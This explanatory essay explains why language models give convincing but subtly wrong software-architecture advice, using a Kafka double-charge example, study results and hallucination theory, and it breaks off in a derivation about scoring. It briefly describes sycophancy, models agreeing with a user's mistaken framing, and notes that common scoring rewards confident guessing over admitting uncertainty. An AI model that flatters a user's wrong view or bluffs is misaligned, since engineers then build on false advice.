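# Plausible but subtly wrong design advice from language models, and why its errors are hard to catch

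## What makes an error in design advice subtle

Software engineers now ask language models, as well as colleagues, design questions such as which database to use, how two services should exchange messages, and where to run the finished system. Developers train a language model to produce likely continuations of text, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. This further training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. Some of the models' design advice looks right but is wrong, and it gets past readers who would immediately reject a broken program.

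### Design discussions and the decisions in them

In a technical design discussion, engineers settle how software will work before they build or change it. Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, recorded 18 pairs of professionals having such a discussion. Each pair had up to 90 minutes to design an app that helps students find bicycle parking on campus. Every pair split the job into parts, such as the overall architecture or the data model, and most worked through them together. While one pair was discussing the architecture, one partner asked a language model about types of database.

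Choosing a database is an architectural decision, meaning a choice about a system's main parts and how they interact that is hard to reverse. After a year, the app holds data in one database's format and its code relies on that database's behaviour, so switching means rewriting both. Engineers judge such a choice partly by quality attributes, the properties a design must deliver beyond its functions, such as low latency (short delays), availability or security. These attributes conflict with one another, and a team can accept less of one to get more of another. But a design must meet every constraint, such as a budget, a hardware limit or two components that cannot run together, and engineers must reject one that doesn't, however good its other properties are.

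The arguments for and against an architectural decision are its design rationale. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) represents each case as a problem *P*, a decision *D* and a rationale *DR* = {*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ}, which contains one or more arguments. Each argument gives one perspective on the decision, such as an advantage or a trade-off. A model can recommend the wrong *D*, or it can justify a sound *D* with a false *A*. The second mistake matters because engineers return to the rationale when they reconsider the decision.

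*Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on 291 design conversations with ChatGPT that developers shared on GitHub between May 2023 and January 2025, and on a survey of 65 practitioners. The conversations contained 376 design tasks, of which 52 concerned architecture. The architecture tasks took a median of 11 rounds of question and answer, compared with 2 for questions about named design patterns, and none ended after a single round. Half of them began with a request for knowledge about design. Nine of the 65 practitioners named help with choosing technology as a benefit, including one whose company had been using a very old set of tools. Both samples were self-selected, and under 6 percent of those invited to take the survey replied, so the figures are weak evidence about engineers in general.

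People vary widely in how much of a design they hand over to the model. Of the 18 pairs that Jackson and colleagues observed, two didn't use the model, others used it as a source of information or had it generate parts of the design, and some had it produce the whole design. The sessions took place in 2023 and early 2024 with GPT-3.5, which has long been superseded, but the range of roles probably doesn't depend on the model. An engineer who asks for a whole design, rather than a single fact, has to check dozens of decisions that somebody else would normally have argued over.

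### Obvious errors, subtle errors and defensible choices

An obvious error shows up on its own as a failed build, a crash or a contradiction that most competent readers notice. A subtle error triggers no automatic warning and fits what a competent reader expects. The distinction depends on how easily an error is detected, not on how much harm it does. A hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, can be obvious or subtle.

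That definition depends on who counts as "competent", because an error that one engineer misses may be obvious to another. In *Assistants, Not Architects*, Sahu, Bothra and colleagues (2026) distinguish architects from subject-matter experts. An architect has broad knowledge of many components and how they interact, but may lack a detailed or current understanding of each one. A subject-matter expert knows one component deeply, including its caveats. Design advice mostly goes to people in the architect's position, and a subtle error is one that fits their expectations.

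Surveys of engineers can reveal only some errors, because respondents cannot report an error they accepted as correct. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 28 of 65 participants complained of generated code that would not run, which is an obvious error. To count the errors that people accept, researchers need a ground truth, an independently established answer against which they score the model's answer. They can then calculate the detection rate, the share of errors that a reader or a check finds, and count false acceptances, cases where somebody approves a wrong answer. False acceptances can result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with less checking than it needs. They can also result from poor calibration. Calibration is agreement between how confident a person or system is and how often it is right, and when it is poor, a confident tone is little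 evidence that an answer is correct.

It is easy to mistake a defensible choice for an error when another architect would have chosen differently. Sahu and colleagues point out that inputs such as cost and operational complexity are subjective and vary across organisations. In their test case, they planned the deployment of one application twice with a constraint solver, a program that searches for designs satisfying a set of rules. The solver picked Linkerd to manage traffic between services when ease of deployment ranked first, and a rival, Istio, in a particular mode when latency ranked first, and neither choice is a mistake. A workable test is to give two architects all the facts and stated requirements. If they still disagree, they are weighing these differently, but if one of them withdraws their choice, there was an error.

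The distinction also affects measurement. Zhou and colleagues compared arguments from five models, all now old, with arguments that human experts had given for 100 real architecture problems. The usual scores are precision, the share of a model's statements that match the ground truth, and recall, the share of the ground truth that the model states. The researchers also read the arguments that didn't match. They classed 64 to 69 percent of the models' arguments as helpful though absent from the experts' rationale, 4 to 5 percent as of uncertain correctness, and 1.6 to 3.2 percent as potentially misleading. Counting every departure from the experts as an error would have overstated the problem many times over and made the few misleading arguments hard to find among the helpful ones.

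### Charging a customer once

Suppose a team runs an online shop. When a customer places an order, one service writes it to Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages in named logs called topics. A payment service reads each order from its topic, calls an outside payment provider to charge the card, and writes a "paid" message to a second topic. The team asks a model how to make sure each customer pays only once for each order.

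One bad answer includes an instruction to import a nonexistent client library for preventing duplicate charges. The build tool can't find the library and stops, and the team loses a few minutes.

Another bad answer tells the team to switch on Kafka's exactly-once processing so that each order goes through once even if a service crashes, and no customer can pay twice. A customer can still pay twice, but the error is easy to miss because the feature exists, the code builds, and on an ordinary day every customer pays once.

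To see why, it helps to know how the guarantee works. A program that reads from Kafka keeps a record of its position in the topic, so that a replacement knows where to resume after a crash. If the program saves its position before doing the work, a crash can leave work undone, which engineers call at-most-once processing. If it saves the position afterwards, a crash can cause the same work twice, which is at-least-once. Kafka's exactly-once feature puts the new position and the output messages into a single transaction, so that both take effect or neither does. The payment provider is outside that transaction:

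1. The payment service reads an order for $40.
2. It calls the provider, which charges the card.
3. The service crashes before it commits the transaction containing the "paid" message and its new position.
4. Kafka aborts the transaction and the position reverts. The restarted service reads the order again and calls the provider again.

The customer has now paid $80. A program set to read only committed messages will find one "paid" message in the second topic. All of Kafka's guarantees have held, so an engineer who inspects the topics will find nothing wrong. The error shows up only when a crash happens in that gap, whether by chance or in a test written to cause one.

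In its documentation, the Apache Kafka project limits exactly-once delivery to "reading, processing and writing data on Kafka topics" and adds that other destinations generally need to cooperate. Confluent, which sells a platform built on Kafka, warns in a tutorial on chaining services together that if a program calls an external service, for instance over HTTP, the guarantees do not apply "and calls can be duplicated". Spring (2023), whose framework many Java programmers use with Kafka, also cautions that a program may read and process the same record several times even under exactly-once, so code that touches outside systems must allow for repeats.

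Yet the same publishers supply the words that make the wrong answer convincing. Apache Kafka defines exactly-once as "Each message is processed once and only once." Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees* says messages are "never lost or read twice even if some part of the system ...". Confluent's *Exactly-Once Semantics Are Possible*, which announced the feature, says a single setting "causes all of the processing to happen exactly once", and gives the limit on remote calls in the next paragraph. To a team building a shop, "processing" an order includes charging for it, and the "system" includes the payment provider. The Kafka developers mean something narrower. Apache Kafka's *KIP-129*, the accepted proposal for the feature in Kafka's stream-processing library, defines the effects of processing as updates to the program's stored state and records sent to Kafka topics, which excludes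 a card charge. Apache Kafka also advises readers to "read the fine print" when other systems claim exactly-once delivery, which makes it easier to believe that Kafka's own claim has no fine print.

The team's phrasing can make the problem worse. If the engineer asks whether exactly-once will prevent double charges, the question already contains the wrong answer, and models tend to agree with the user's stated view whether or not it is right, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

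A correct answer moves the protection against duplicate charges to the provider and relies on idempotency, which means that an operation has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the caller attaches a unique key to each request, and Stripe saves the first result under that key and returns it for any repeat. If the retry uses the same key, "the customer is charged only once", according to Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*. The key has to belong to the order, because a payment service that generates a new key each time it reads the order will charge the customer again.

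The example also shows why harm is a poor way to define subtlety. Suppose the team holds the same false belief about a service that sends customers' new addresses to an outside delivery firm. If a crash causes an address to be sent twice, the second copy overwrites the first. (Confluent uses address updates to illustrate a naturally idempotent operation.) The error is harmless here but just as hard to see.

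### Five kinds of subtle error

The Kafka answer stretches a true statement too far. Other subtle errors arise differently:

- A true statement applied outside its scope: Kafka's exactly-once guarantee, extended to a card charge.
- A missing constraint: advice to retry a payment with the same key at any time, without the fact that Stripe may drop a key once it is 24 hours old and then treats its reuse as a new request.
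- Outdated practice: Docker as the program that runs containers (packaged applications) under the management system Kubernetes, which has deprecated its direct Docker integration.
- The right kind of component for the wrong system: Knative, a platform for serverless operation, in a plan for a team that never asked for serverless operation.
- A trade-off stated backwards: advice to write payment records to Kafka without waiting for acknowledgement because that is safer, when it is faster and risks losing them.

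Sahu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini to plan the deployment of a hotel-booking application made of 18 small services, with ease of deployment as the first priority and latency as the second. The two gave much the same plan, and the researchers examined ChatGPT's. It largely reproduced the components recommended in the application's own documentation, including Docker, and it ran some services on Knative because the documentation mentioned serverless deployment. The plan still used Docker when the researchers put latency first. An engineer who checked the plan against the documentation would have found that they agreed. Docker also works for this application, but it needs extra configuration. Choosing it was an error rather than a matter of taste because the request had put ease of deployment first.

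Missing constraints can be harder to spot because they may concern the team's own equipment. In a second case, Sahu and colleagues used their solver to plan a network for training machine-learning models. The highest-ranked way to balance traffic, PacketSpray, needed network cards with a large buffer for reordering data. The highest-ranked way to move data, RDMA, needed cards that support it. No card in the inventory met both requirements. A plan that paired the two would seem sound even to someone who knew both technologies, unless they also had the card inventory.

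Errors of scope can also make advice too cautious. Sahu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write specifications for common components, and one of these ruled out using Linkerd with Docker because of an obscure conflict between two specific versions. A team that followed this advice would drop a workable option, and no crash or failed build would reveal the mistake. The researchers had required a verifiable reference for every statement, but when they checked the references behind the incorrect ones, they found poor or incomplete sources.

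## How accurate models are on questions of architecture

Researchers have asked models for facts about components, for whole deployment plans, for the reasons behind decisions, and for designs that meet written requirements. Scores range from 100 percent correct to below 20 percent, and much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers asked and how they marked the answers. The newest models tested belong to the GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 generation, which is slightly older than the strongest public models of late 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4).

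### Facts about single components

Sahu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write specifications for 16 components. Each specification was a machine-readable list of what a component achieves, what it needs in order to run and what it conflicts with. Five components were data-centre hardware, such as switches and graphics processors, and 11 were software for running applications made of many small services. A human expert wrote specifications for the same components, and the researchers compared the two sets property by property.

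The model's hardware specifications were almost identical to the expert's, and the researchers put their accuracy at 100 percent. For software, the model listed 45 properties. Of these, 11 were also on the expert's list, 14 were correct but not on it, and 20 were wrong, an error rate of 44 percent (the researchers give 43). The model also left out 22 properties that the expert had listed.

The contrast is probably due to where the facts are recorded. A switch's data sheet gives its port speeds and buffer sizes, but facts about software, as the researchers point out, are scattered across blogs, forums and social media posts that may be incomplete, outdated or contradictory.

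Accuracy varied within the software group. For Docker and Docker Swarm, which runs Docker containers across several machines, the model gave five properties, all correct, and missed none. For CRI-O, a less familiar program for running containers under Kubernetes, four of its six properties were wrong. The model also got three of five wrong for the widely used Istio and missed four more, so popularity doesn't explain the difference. Docker may have been easier because it has few conditions to get wrong. The expert listed two for Docker and at least six for Linkerd.

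Some of the mistakes were restrictions that don't exist. The Kubernetes autoscaler, which adds or removes copies of a service as demand changes, needs a system that manages containers. The model's specification allowed only Kubernetes in that role, which excluded Knative, even though Knative also works and was in the prompt. An engineer who reads that the Kubernetes autoscaler requires Kubernetes has no reason to check.

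The 44 percent figure deserves some caution. One expert's list defined what counted as wrong. There were only 45 properties, so a second expert who overturned five verdicts would move the rate by 11 points. The researchers were also presenting a rival tool, a constraint solver called Kepler that works from specifications an expert has checked, and poor results from an unaided model strengthen the argument for it. However, they counted as correct 14 properties that their expert had left out, which researchers who wanted a bad result could easily have marked as errors.

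### A whole deployment plan

A wrong fact about one component matters most when someone combines that component with others. Sahu and colleagues compared ChatGPT's plan for the hotel-booking application with their solver's plan. With ease of deployment as the first priority and latency as the second, the plans were as follows:

| Role | ChatGPT | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Running containers | Docker | containerd |
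| Managing containers | Kubernetes and Knative | Kubernetes |
| Scaling with demand | Kubernetes and Knative | Kubernetes autoscaler |
| Managing traffic between services | Istio, sidecar mode | Linkerd |
| Calls between services | gRPC | gRPC |

Kubernetes works with containerd through its standard interface for container runtimes, so the team avoids the extra configuration that Docker needs. Using Knative with Kubernetes gives the team two systems to learn and debug when one would have been enough. Istio's sidecar mode puts a small proxy next to every service, and passing requests through these proxies takes time.

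To measure how that last choice affects delay, the researchers ran the application on ten machines at 90 requests a second and changed only the component that manages traffic. Linkerd and Istio's newer ambient mode had similar delays at the 90th percentile, the point that only the slowest tenth of requests exceed, and both were faster there than Istio's sidecar mode. Ambient mode had the lowest median delay.

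Only the verdict on the choice of traffic manager is based on a measurement. The verdicts on Docker and Knative rest on argument, and ChatGPT's answer on Docker has some merit. The researchers define ease of deployment as needing little effort beyond the standard documentation, and the application's own documentation recommends Docker, so a team that follows it is arguably taking the easy route. The counterargument is that the documentation is outdated, so the team will meet problems it doesn't cover. That seems right to me in practice, but nobody timed the work.

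When the researchers put latency first, ChatGPT's second plan switched to ambient mode, dropped Knative and agreed with the solver on everything except Docker. The case gives examples of errors but can't show how often they occur, because it covers one application and an unnamed version of ChatGPT, whose output varies from run to run. The researchers accept that further prompting can improve such a plan. But the engineer then has to recognise which suggestions are poor, and an engineer who could do that reliably would have less need of the plan.

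### Questions about an existing system

Engineers also ask models how an existing system works, often before they change it. In an early study, *Do Large Language Models Contain Software Architectural Knowledge?*, Soliman and Keim tested GPT-3.5, then the newest stable version, on the architecture of HDFS, the Hadoop Distributed File System. HDFS is an open-source program that spreads large files over many machines.

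Fourteen software engineers on a master's course, with an average of three years in industry, first built the ground truth for seven parts of HDFS from 46 design documents, the developers' discussions of each change and the source code. One of the researchers verified the result. Each engineer then questioned the model in their own words, without giving it any documents, and rated how trustworthy each answer was. This produced 236 questions and answers. A researcher who had not helped build the ground truth marked every point in every answer and confirmed the false ones against the HDFS sources.

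| Subject of the questions | Number | Precision | Recall | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components and the connections between them | 81 | 0.508 | 0.574 | 2.8 |
| Solutions for quality attributes | 87 | 0.333 | 0.588 | 2.2 |
| Reasons for decisions | 68 | 0.345 | 0.620 | 2.7 |
| Average | | 0.395 | 0.594 | 2.6 |

On average, GPT-3.5 gave about three false points for every two true ones, and it found roughly six in ten of the points it should have found.

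The false points were often good answers to a slightly different question. In 87 percent of the wrong answers about quality attributes, the model named other solutions for the same attribute. One engineer asked which patterns make the block-management part of HDFS easier to maintain. The ground truth was a layered architecture, but the model offered the Strategy and Observer patterns, which do make software easier to maintain but don't serve that purpose in this part of HDFS. The model made the same kind of mistake in 67 percent of cases when asked about the reasons for decisions. The mistake was less dominant for components, where the model included parts of other subsystems in 42 percent of the questions and confused components with the connections between them in 34 percent.

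A reader who knows the Observer pattern would expect to find it in a well-maintained system, so these errors closely fit the definition of a subtle error. General knowledge of architecture makes the wrong answer more convincing, and a reader can refute it only by checking the code or the design documents.

Among the questions about reasons, the model did worst on those about alternatives that developers had rejected. These alternatives leave no trace in the code. They are also what an engineer most needs to know about when reopening a decision, because the team may otherwise adopt an option that their predecessors rejected for good reason.

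The marking was sometimes strict. For one question about a component's quality attributes, the ground truth included "high availability" and the marker counted "data availability" as false. More lenient marking would raise the precision somewhat, but it would probably still be low.

The engineers gave low trust ratings mostly because the arguments were unclear (59 percent of the poorly rated answers) or because the answer offered no evidence (49 percent). They trusted the answers on components most, and those were the most precise. The ratings might suggest that engineers can spot bad answers about parts they know well, since these engineers had just spent weeks, or at least many hours, with the documents for the parts they were asking about. An engineer who asks because they don't know the answer is in a much weaker position, and the ratings are little evidence of how well they would spot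 a bad one.

*LLMs for Software Architecture Knowledge* (Soliman, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026) tests seven later models on 229 questions from the same collection. The models include GPT-4o and its smaller version, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large, and a Llama model further trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. As before, most of the models had higher recall than precision, and precision was lowest on solutions for quality attributes. Size helped only up to a point, as GPT-4o and Mistral Large did no better than mid-sized models. The Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1 output beat both of them on quality attributes and on the precision of its reasons for decisions.

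The same study compared the models' mistakes. GPT-4o and its smaller version shared more of their false answers than of their true ones, as did Mistral and Llama. An engineer who checks one model's answer with another may therefore get the same mistake from both. The DeepSeek-trained model overlapped less with the others, especially in its false answers, so its agreement would be better evidence that an answer is correct.

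Both HDFS studies tested what models had retained from training. Engineers can now have a model read the code in the repository before it answers, which neither study tried. I expect this would prevent many of the confusions between subsystems, but it would help less with questions about rejected alternatives unless the model could also read the old discussions.

### Reasons for a decision somebody has already made

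In the study of design rationale by Zhou and colleagues, precision was lower still, between 0.24 and 0.28 depending on the prompt, but most of the unmatched arguments were helpful extras. With a plain prompt, the models produced an average of 455 arguments, against about 198 from the experts. Of the models' arguments, 124 matched the experts', which gives a precision of 0.27, and only 14 were wrong or misleading. Precision counts every unmatched argument against a model, so one that gives five good reasons where an expert gave two cannot score above 0.4.

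The HDFS precision doesn't shrink in this way, because a part of HDFS either uses a pattern or doesn't, and the researchers checked each false point against the sources. A precision of 0.395 therefore means that most of the points were wrong, allowing for some harsh marking. The two studies report similar precision, but the HDFS figure implies an error rate near 60 percent and the other about 3 percent.

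Three percent of the arguments were misleading, an average of 14 per 100 rationales, so as many as one rationale in seven could contain a misleading argument. GPT-4, the strongest model in the group, produced eight. When the researchers split the work among five copies of a model with different roles, including a reviewer of the analysis, the average fell to about eight.

One misleading argument concerned a program whose parts needed different versions of Microsoft's .NET framework. The accepted solution was to run them as separate processes, which solved the version problem. GPT-3.5 justified this by saying that separate processes use system resources more efficiently and improve performance. That reason was false, because separate processes have to send each other data, and packing and unpacking each message takes time. An engineer who believed it and later needed more speed might keep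 the processes separate. When the researchers told the same model to work through the advantages and then the disadvantages, it included the communication overhead and reached a better conclusion.

More broadly, only 16 percent of the rationales from the plain prompt discussed any drawback of the decision. A rationale that lists only true advantages scores well because none of its arguments is misleading, but it can still mislead by leaving out the drawbacks.

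The 3 percent figure may be too low for design advice in general, for two reasons. First, the researchers took each decision from an accepted or favoured answer on Stack Overflow or GitHub and asked the models only to justify it, and finding true arguments for a good decision is easier than making one. Second, the people who classified the arguments would have marked a wrong one as helpful if it looked right to them. However, the models were weak by present standards, and two were small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so current models may make fewer errors. I don't know whether, on balance, 3 percent is too low or too high.

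### Multiple choice and free answers

Newer models do very well on multiple-choice questions about software architecture. For *SAKE*, Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam (2026) wrote 2,154 such questions, each with four options and one right answer. They took their eight categories from two standard textbooks and checked one another's questions. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 89 and 94 percent. The leading models differed by a fraction of a point, so the test barely distinguishes them.

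Quality attributes were the easiest category, with an average score of 98 percent. Architectural solutions, where the model must choose the measure that will produce a required effect, were the hardest, at just under 90. Scores in that category also fell as the questions grew longer. GPT-5.4 dropped from 95 percent on the shortest questions to 87 on the longest, although on the test as a whole it did slightly better on long questions than on short ones. Santilli and colleagues think that longer scenarios bring in more measures that nearly fit. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, models could do worse on real projects, whose descriptions are far longer than the 266 words at which the longest group began. But the shortest group in this category had only about 40 questions, so two or three answers change its score by several points.

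A score of 94 percent is weak evidence of how well a model handles open design, mainly because the question writer has already done most of the designing. The writer picks out the relevant facts, states the constraints, and guarantees that exactly one of four options is right. An engineer with a real problem gets none of that help. In the example of the online shop that wants to charge each customer once, a model might well choose an idempotency key over Kafka's exactly-once setting if the question listed both and mentioned a crash after the charge. But the team had not thought of the crash and asked only about the Kafka setting, which was the wrong option. Multiple choice also can't show whether a model would leave out a constraint in its own design, because the model answers with a single letter.

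The researchers capped answers at 10 tokens, or 16 for the GPT models (a token is a word or part of one), so the models could not write out any reasoning first. The models might have done better with more room. Santilli and colleagues treat a high score as a minimum requirement and say that the test doesn't measure design decisions on a concrete system.

*QUARCH* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,671 questions about computer architecture in the hardware sense, meaning processors, memory and the links between them, so its results don't transfer directly to software. Ten models scored from 84 to 91 percent on recall of facts, but the same models scored from 34 to 73 percent on questions that required analysis, design or implementation. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick were three points apart on recall and 40 points apart on reasoning, so their recall scores alone would be a poor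 basis for choosing between them.

Part of the gap comes from the question format. The recall questions were mostly multiple choice, where a guess is right a quarter of the time, while the reasoning questions mostly required a written answer. Another model graded the written answers and agreed with human experts on 89 percent of a sample. But the format can't explain why some models lost 15 points and others lost 50.

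Domain experts who graded the answers found that models often made unusual assumptions when a question left a convention unstated. For example, nearly all computers number their memory byte by byte, and engineers rarely say so, but some models numbered it in larger units and calculated from that. These models answered correctly once the prompt stated the convention. Models also lost track of a system's state as its parts interacted, and so misjudged how a local change would affect the whole.

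Models have improved on this kind of question. A version of GPT-5 that answered without first working through the problem scored 48 percent on reasoning, compared with 73 percent for GPT-5.2, while their recall scores differed by only two points. On the design questions alone, GPT-5.2 scored 79 percent. Given this trend, the models of late 2026 will probably score higher, but it is unclear how much higher, and the set contains only about 140 questions on design and implementation combined.

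### From requirements to a design

*Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the architect's actual task. Its benchmark, R2ABench, contains 68 projects, 17 from graduate courses and 51 from GitHub, each with written requirements and a reference architecture diagram. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder each had to turn the requirements into a diagram in a text notation that a program can read and compare. The models worked either alone or inside one of three agent frameworks, which are programs that let a model plan, use tools and revise its work.

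Of 1,088 diagrams, 866 were valid. The valid ones included 67 to 85 percent of the components in the reference, depending on the model and framework. The relations between components, meaning which one calls or sends data to which, were less accurate. The researchers scored these by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high, and no combination of model and framework scored above 0.18.

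A low score could mean that the requirements lack the needed information. Li and colleagues checked this by examining 233 of the relations that the models had missed. They judged that 65 of them, or 28 percent, did not follow from the requirements at all, so a model could only have guessed them. When they scored the models only on relations that followed directly, the overall F1 was still only 0.11.

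I think this score still exaggerates the problem, for the same reason that precision did with design rationale. The models added nearly 24,000 relations that weren't in the reference diagrams and missed about 8,000 that were. Each added relation counted as an error, but the reference diagrams are sparse. Those from the courses average 23 components and only nine relations, and a system of 23 parts surely has more than nine connections. Some of the relations counted as invented were probably real ones that a student hadn't drawn.

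Comparing the designs with the requirements themselves avoids this difficulty. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether anything in the diagram addressed each requirement. The designs covered nearly 70 percent of all requirements, but fewer of the architecturally significant ones, which should shape the system's structure and whose omission takes the most work to repair later. They covered 49 percent of these in the course projects and 58 percent in the projects from GitHub.

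The judge also rated each design from 1 to 5. Every model and framework scored between 3.4 and 4.0 for readability but between 1.6 and 2.6 for traceability, which is how well a reader can connect the parts of the design with the requirements behind them. Somebody reviewing one of these clear, well-organised diagrams therefore has to go back through the requirements line by line to notice that one is missing. The ratings are rough. Human reviewers scored 272 of the diagrams, and 73 percent of the judge's scores fell within one point of theirs, which is a loose standard on a five-point scale.

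The agent frameworks didn't solve the problem. Some brought some models' diagrams closer to the reference, but GPT-5 working alone was rated best for completeness, faithfulness to the requirements and structural soundness. Qwen3-Coder in one framework came closest to the reference diagrams but was rated worse than GPT-5 alone on all three, so ranking the models only by resemblance to a reference would have put the wrong one first.

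Another obstacle is that each study uses its own data and marking, which *ArchBench* (Adnan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) addresses with a shared platform. It currently offers five tasks and a public table of results. In one task, a model reads a description of a design problem and writes a record of a decision, with its reasons. In the others, models generate services or parts of services, or match passages of architecture documents to the code that implements them. The paper reports no scores.

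The platform marks a decision by measuring how similar the model's text is to the original record, and some of these measures count shared words and phrases. Two records about the online shop could agree in nearly every word while one relied on Kafka to prevent double charges and the other on the payment provider. Such a measure would rate them as very similar, even though the design that relied on Kafka would charge customers twice. Adnan and colleagues acknowledge that these measures may not capture architectural quality, and that their tests of generated code check whether it works and not whether its design is good.

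### Models beside architects

Human architects also miss things, so error rates for models are more informative when compared with those for people. *Towards Supporting Quality Architecture Evaluation with LLM Tools* (Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison, and the results mostly favoured the model.

Nine teams of six undergraduates used an established procedure, the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, to evaluate an architecture for a delivery business that was moving from a single large program to a set of small services. In this method, a team writes scenarios, such as a surge in orders, and then looks for decisions that create a risk, decisions that a scenario's success depends on, and decisions that improve one quality attribute but worsen another. The researchers dropped two teams for poor work, then gave the other seven teams' reports to Microsoft Copilot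 and asked it to carry out the same analysis.

Copilot found more trade-offs than each team of students did. One team found risks in four of its scenarios, and Copilot found risks in those four and five others. Another team identified no decisions on which a scenario depended, while Copilot identified six. Copilot's choice of the most important scenarios differed sharply from the students' in only four of 30 cases. Two of the researchers, each with more than 20 years in the field, also worked through the case to provide a ground truth, which a third reviewed. The researchers conclude that Copilot's analysis was in most cases better and more accurate than the manual one and took much less effort.

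The result is credible, though limited, and it fits the high recall that models showed on HDFS and in design rationale. Models are good at listing things that a person might overlook. But Copilot started from the students' finished reports, so it had their ideas to build on, and the students were novices. The experienced architects also co-wrote the study, and they built their ground truth by refining the two best teams' scenarios. Capilla and colleagues warn that a model tends to "always return something", whether or not there is something to find. They also note that not every extra risk is serious enough to rule out a scenario. A team that had found four risks and now has nine still has to work out which of the five new ones are real.

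## Why training produces wrong answers that look right

A language model answers nearly every design question, and its wrong answers usually have the same form as its right ones. Training explains much of this. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it on examples of good answers, people's ratings and tasks that a program can mark, and choose between versions partly by scores on standard tests. These steps make models more accurate, but they tend to remove the most noticeable errors first.

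### Predicting text

During pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. Nobody labels the statements in that text as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses photographs of pets to illustrate why some errors persist. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled photographs. If the labels are the pets' birthdays, it will keep making mistakes, because nothing in a photograph reveals a birthday. Similarly, larger models stop making mistakes in spelling and matching brackets because these follow consistent patterns, but arbitrary facts that rarely appear in the text have no pattern to learn.

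Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this observation into a theorem. They imagine a separate task in which a program receives a statement and has to decide whether it is valid. Half the statements are true ones from the training text, and half are false ones drawn at random from a set *E* of plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do this task if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of falsehoods in the set. The theorem is:

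*g* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here *g* is the share of the model's own statements that are false, *m* is the share of statements it misjudges in the separate task, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the task, where each falsehood has a share of 1/(2|*E*|). If the model wrongly accepts a falsehood, it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it generates the statement more than twice as often as the task contains it. If the model wrongly rejects true statements, it gives them too little probability, and most of the remainder goes to false ones.

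For example, suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all. It is wrong only about the correct date, but that date makes up half of the task, so *m* is 1/2. Since the model accepts nothing, *δ* is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7 percent.

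A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would predict text badly and *δ* would be large. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because a model that gives these statements too much or too little total probability can improve its predictions by correcting that. So even if the training text contained no errors, a model that learned to predict it well would still produce some false statements.

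Models are most likely to get rarely documented facts wrong. An earlier form of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, ties the rate of false statements to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If many facts of some kind appear only once, many others of that kind probably never appear, and the model can only guess at those. Kalai and colleagues give the example of birthdays. If 20 percent of them appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. (The full bound subtracts some small terms, which come to about two percentage points with 100 million training examples.) Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the text.

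Much architectural knowledge rarely appears in training text. Docker appears in countless tutorials, but a conflict between particular versions of two components may appear in only one forum thread. This difference in frequency may be why the model that Sahu and colleagues tested described hardware so much more accurately than software, although they didn't measure how often each fact appears in training text. Facts about a team's own equipment, such as the buffer size of its network cards, usually don't appear there at all.

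Even when a pretrained model hasn't learned a fact, it has learned very well what an answer should look like. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates, all in the requested format. In design advice, the equivalent is an invented default value, version number or time limit. A model that never learned how long Stripe keeps an idempotency key can still give a number of hours, and an engineer who doesn't know the correct figure has no reason to doubt it.

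The theorem doesn't explain every false statement. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, so few of them should be one-off facts, yet invented references were among the best-known errors of language models. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The theorem also assumes clean data, while real training text contains mistakes and outdated advice. Facts about software are also less arbitrary than birthdays, so a model can often infer a component's properties from those of similar components. When the component is an exception, the model will probably infer the properties a competent engineer would have expected.

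Kalai and colleagues also leave out errors that depend on something the user did not state. In their example, the user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. Design advice that is wrong because the user left out a constraint has the same problem. Better knowledge of the world would not prevent the error, because the model needs to ask the user what the constraint is.

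### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to ask such questions or to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as saying "I don't know."

To see what a penalty would change, suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A model whose answer has a chance *p* of being right can expect this score if it answers:

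*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

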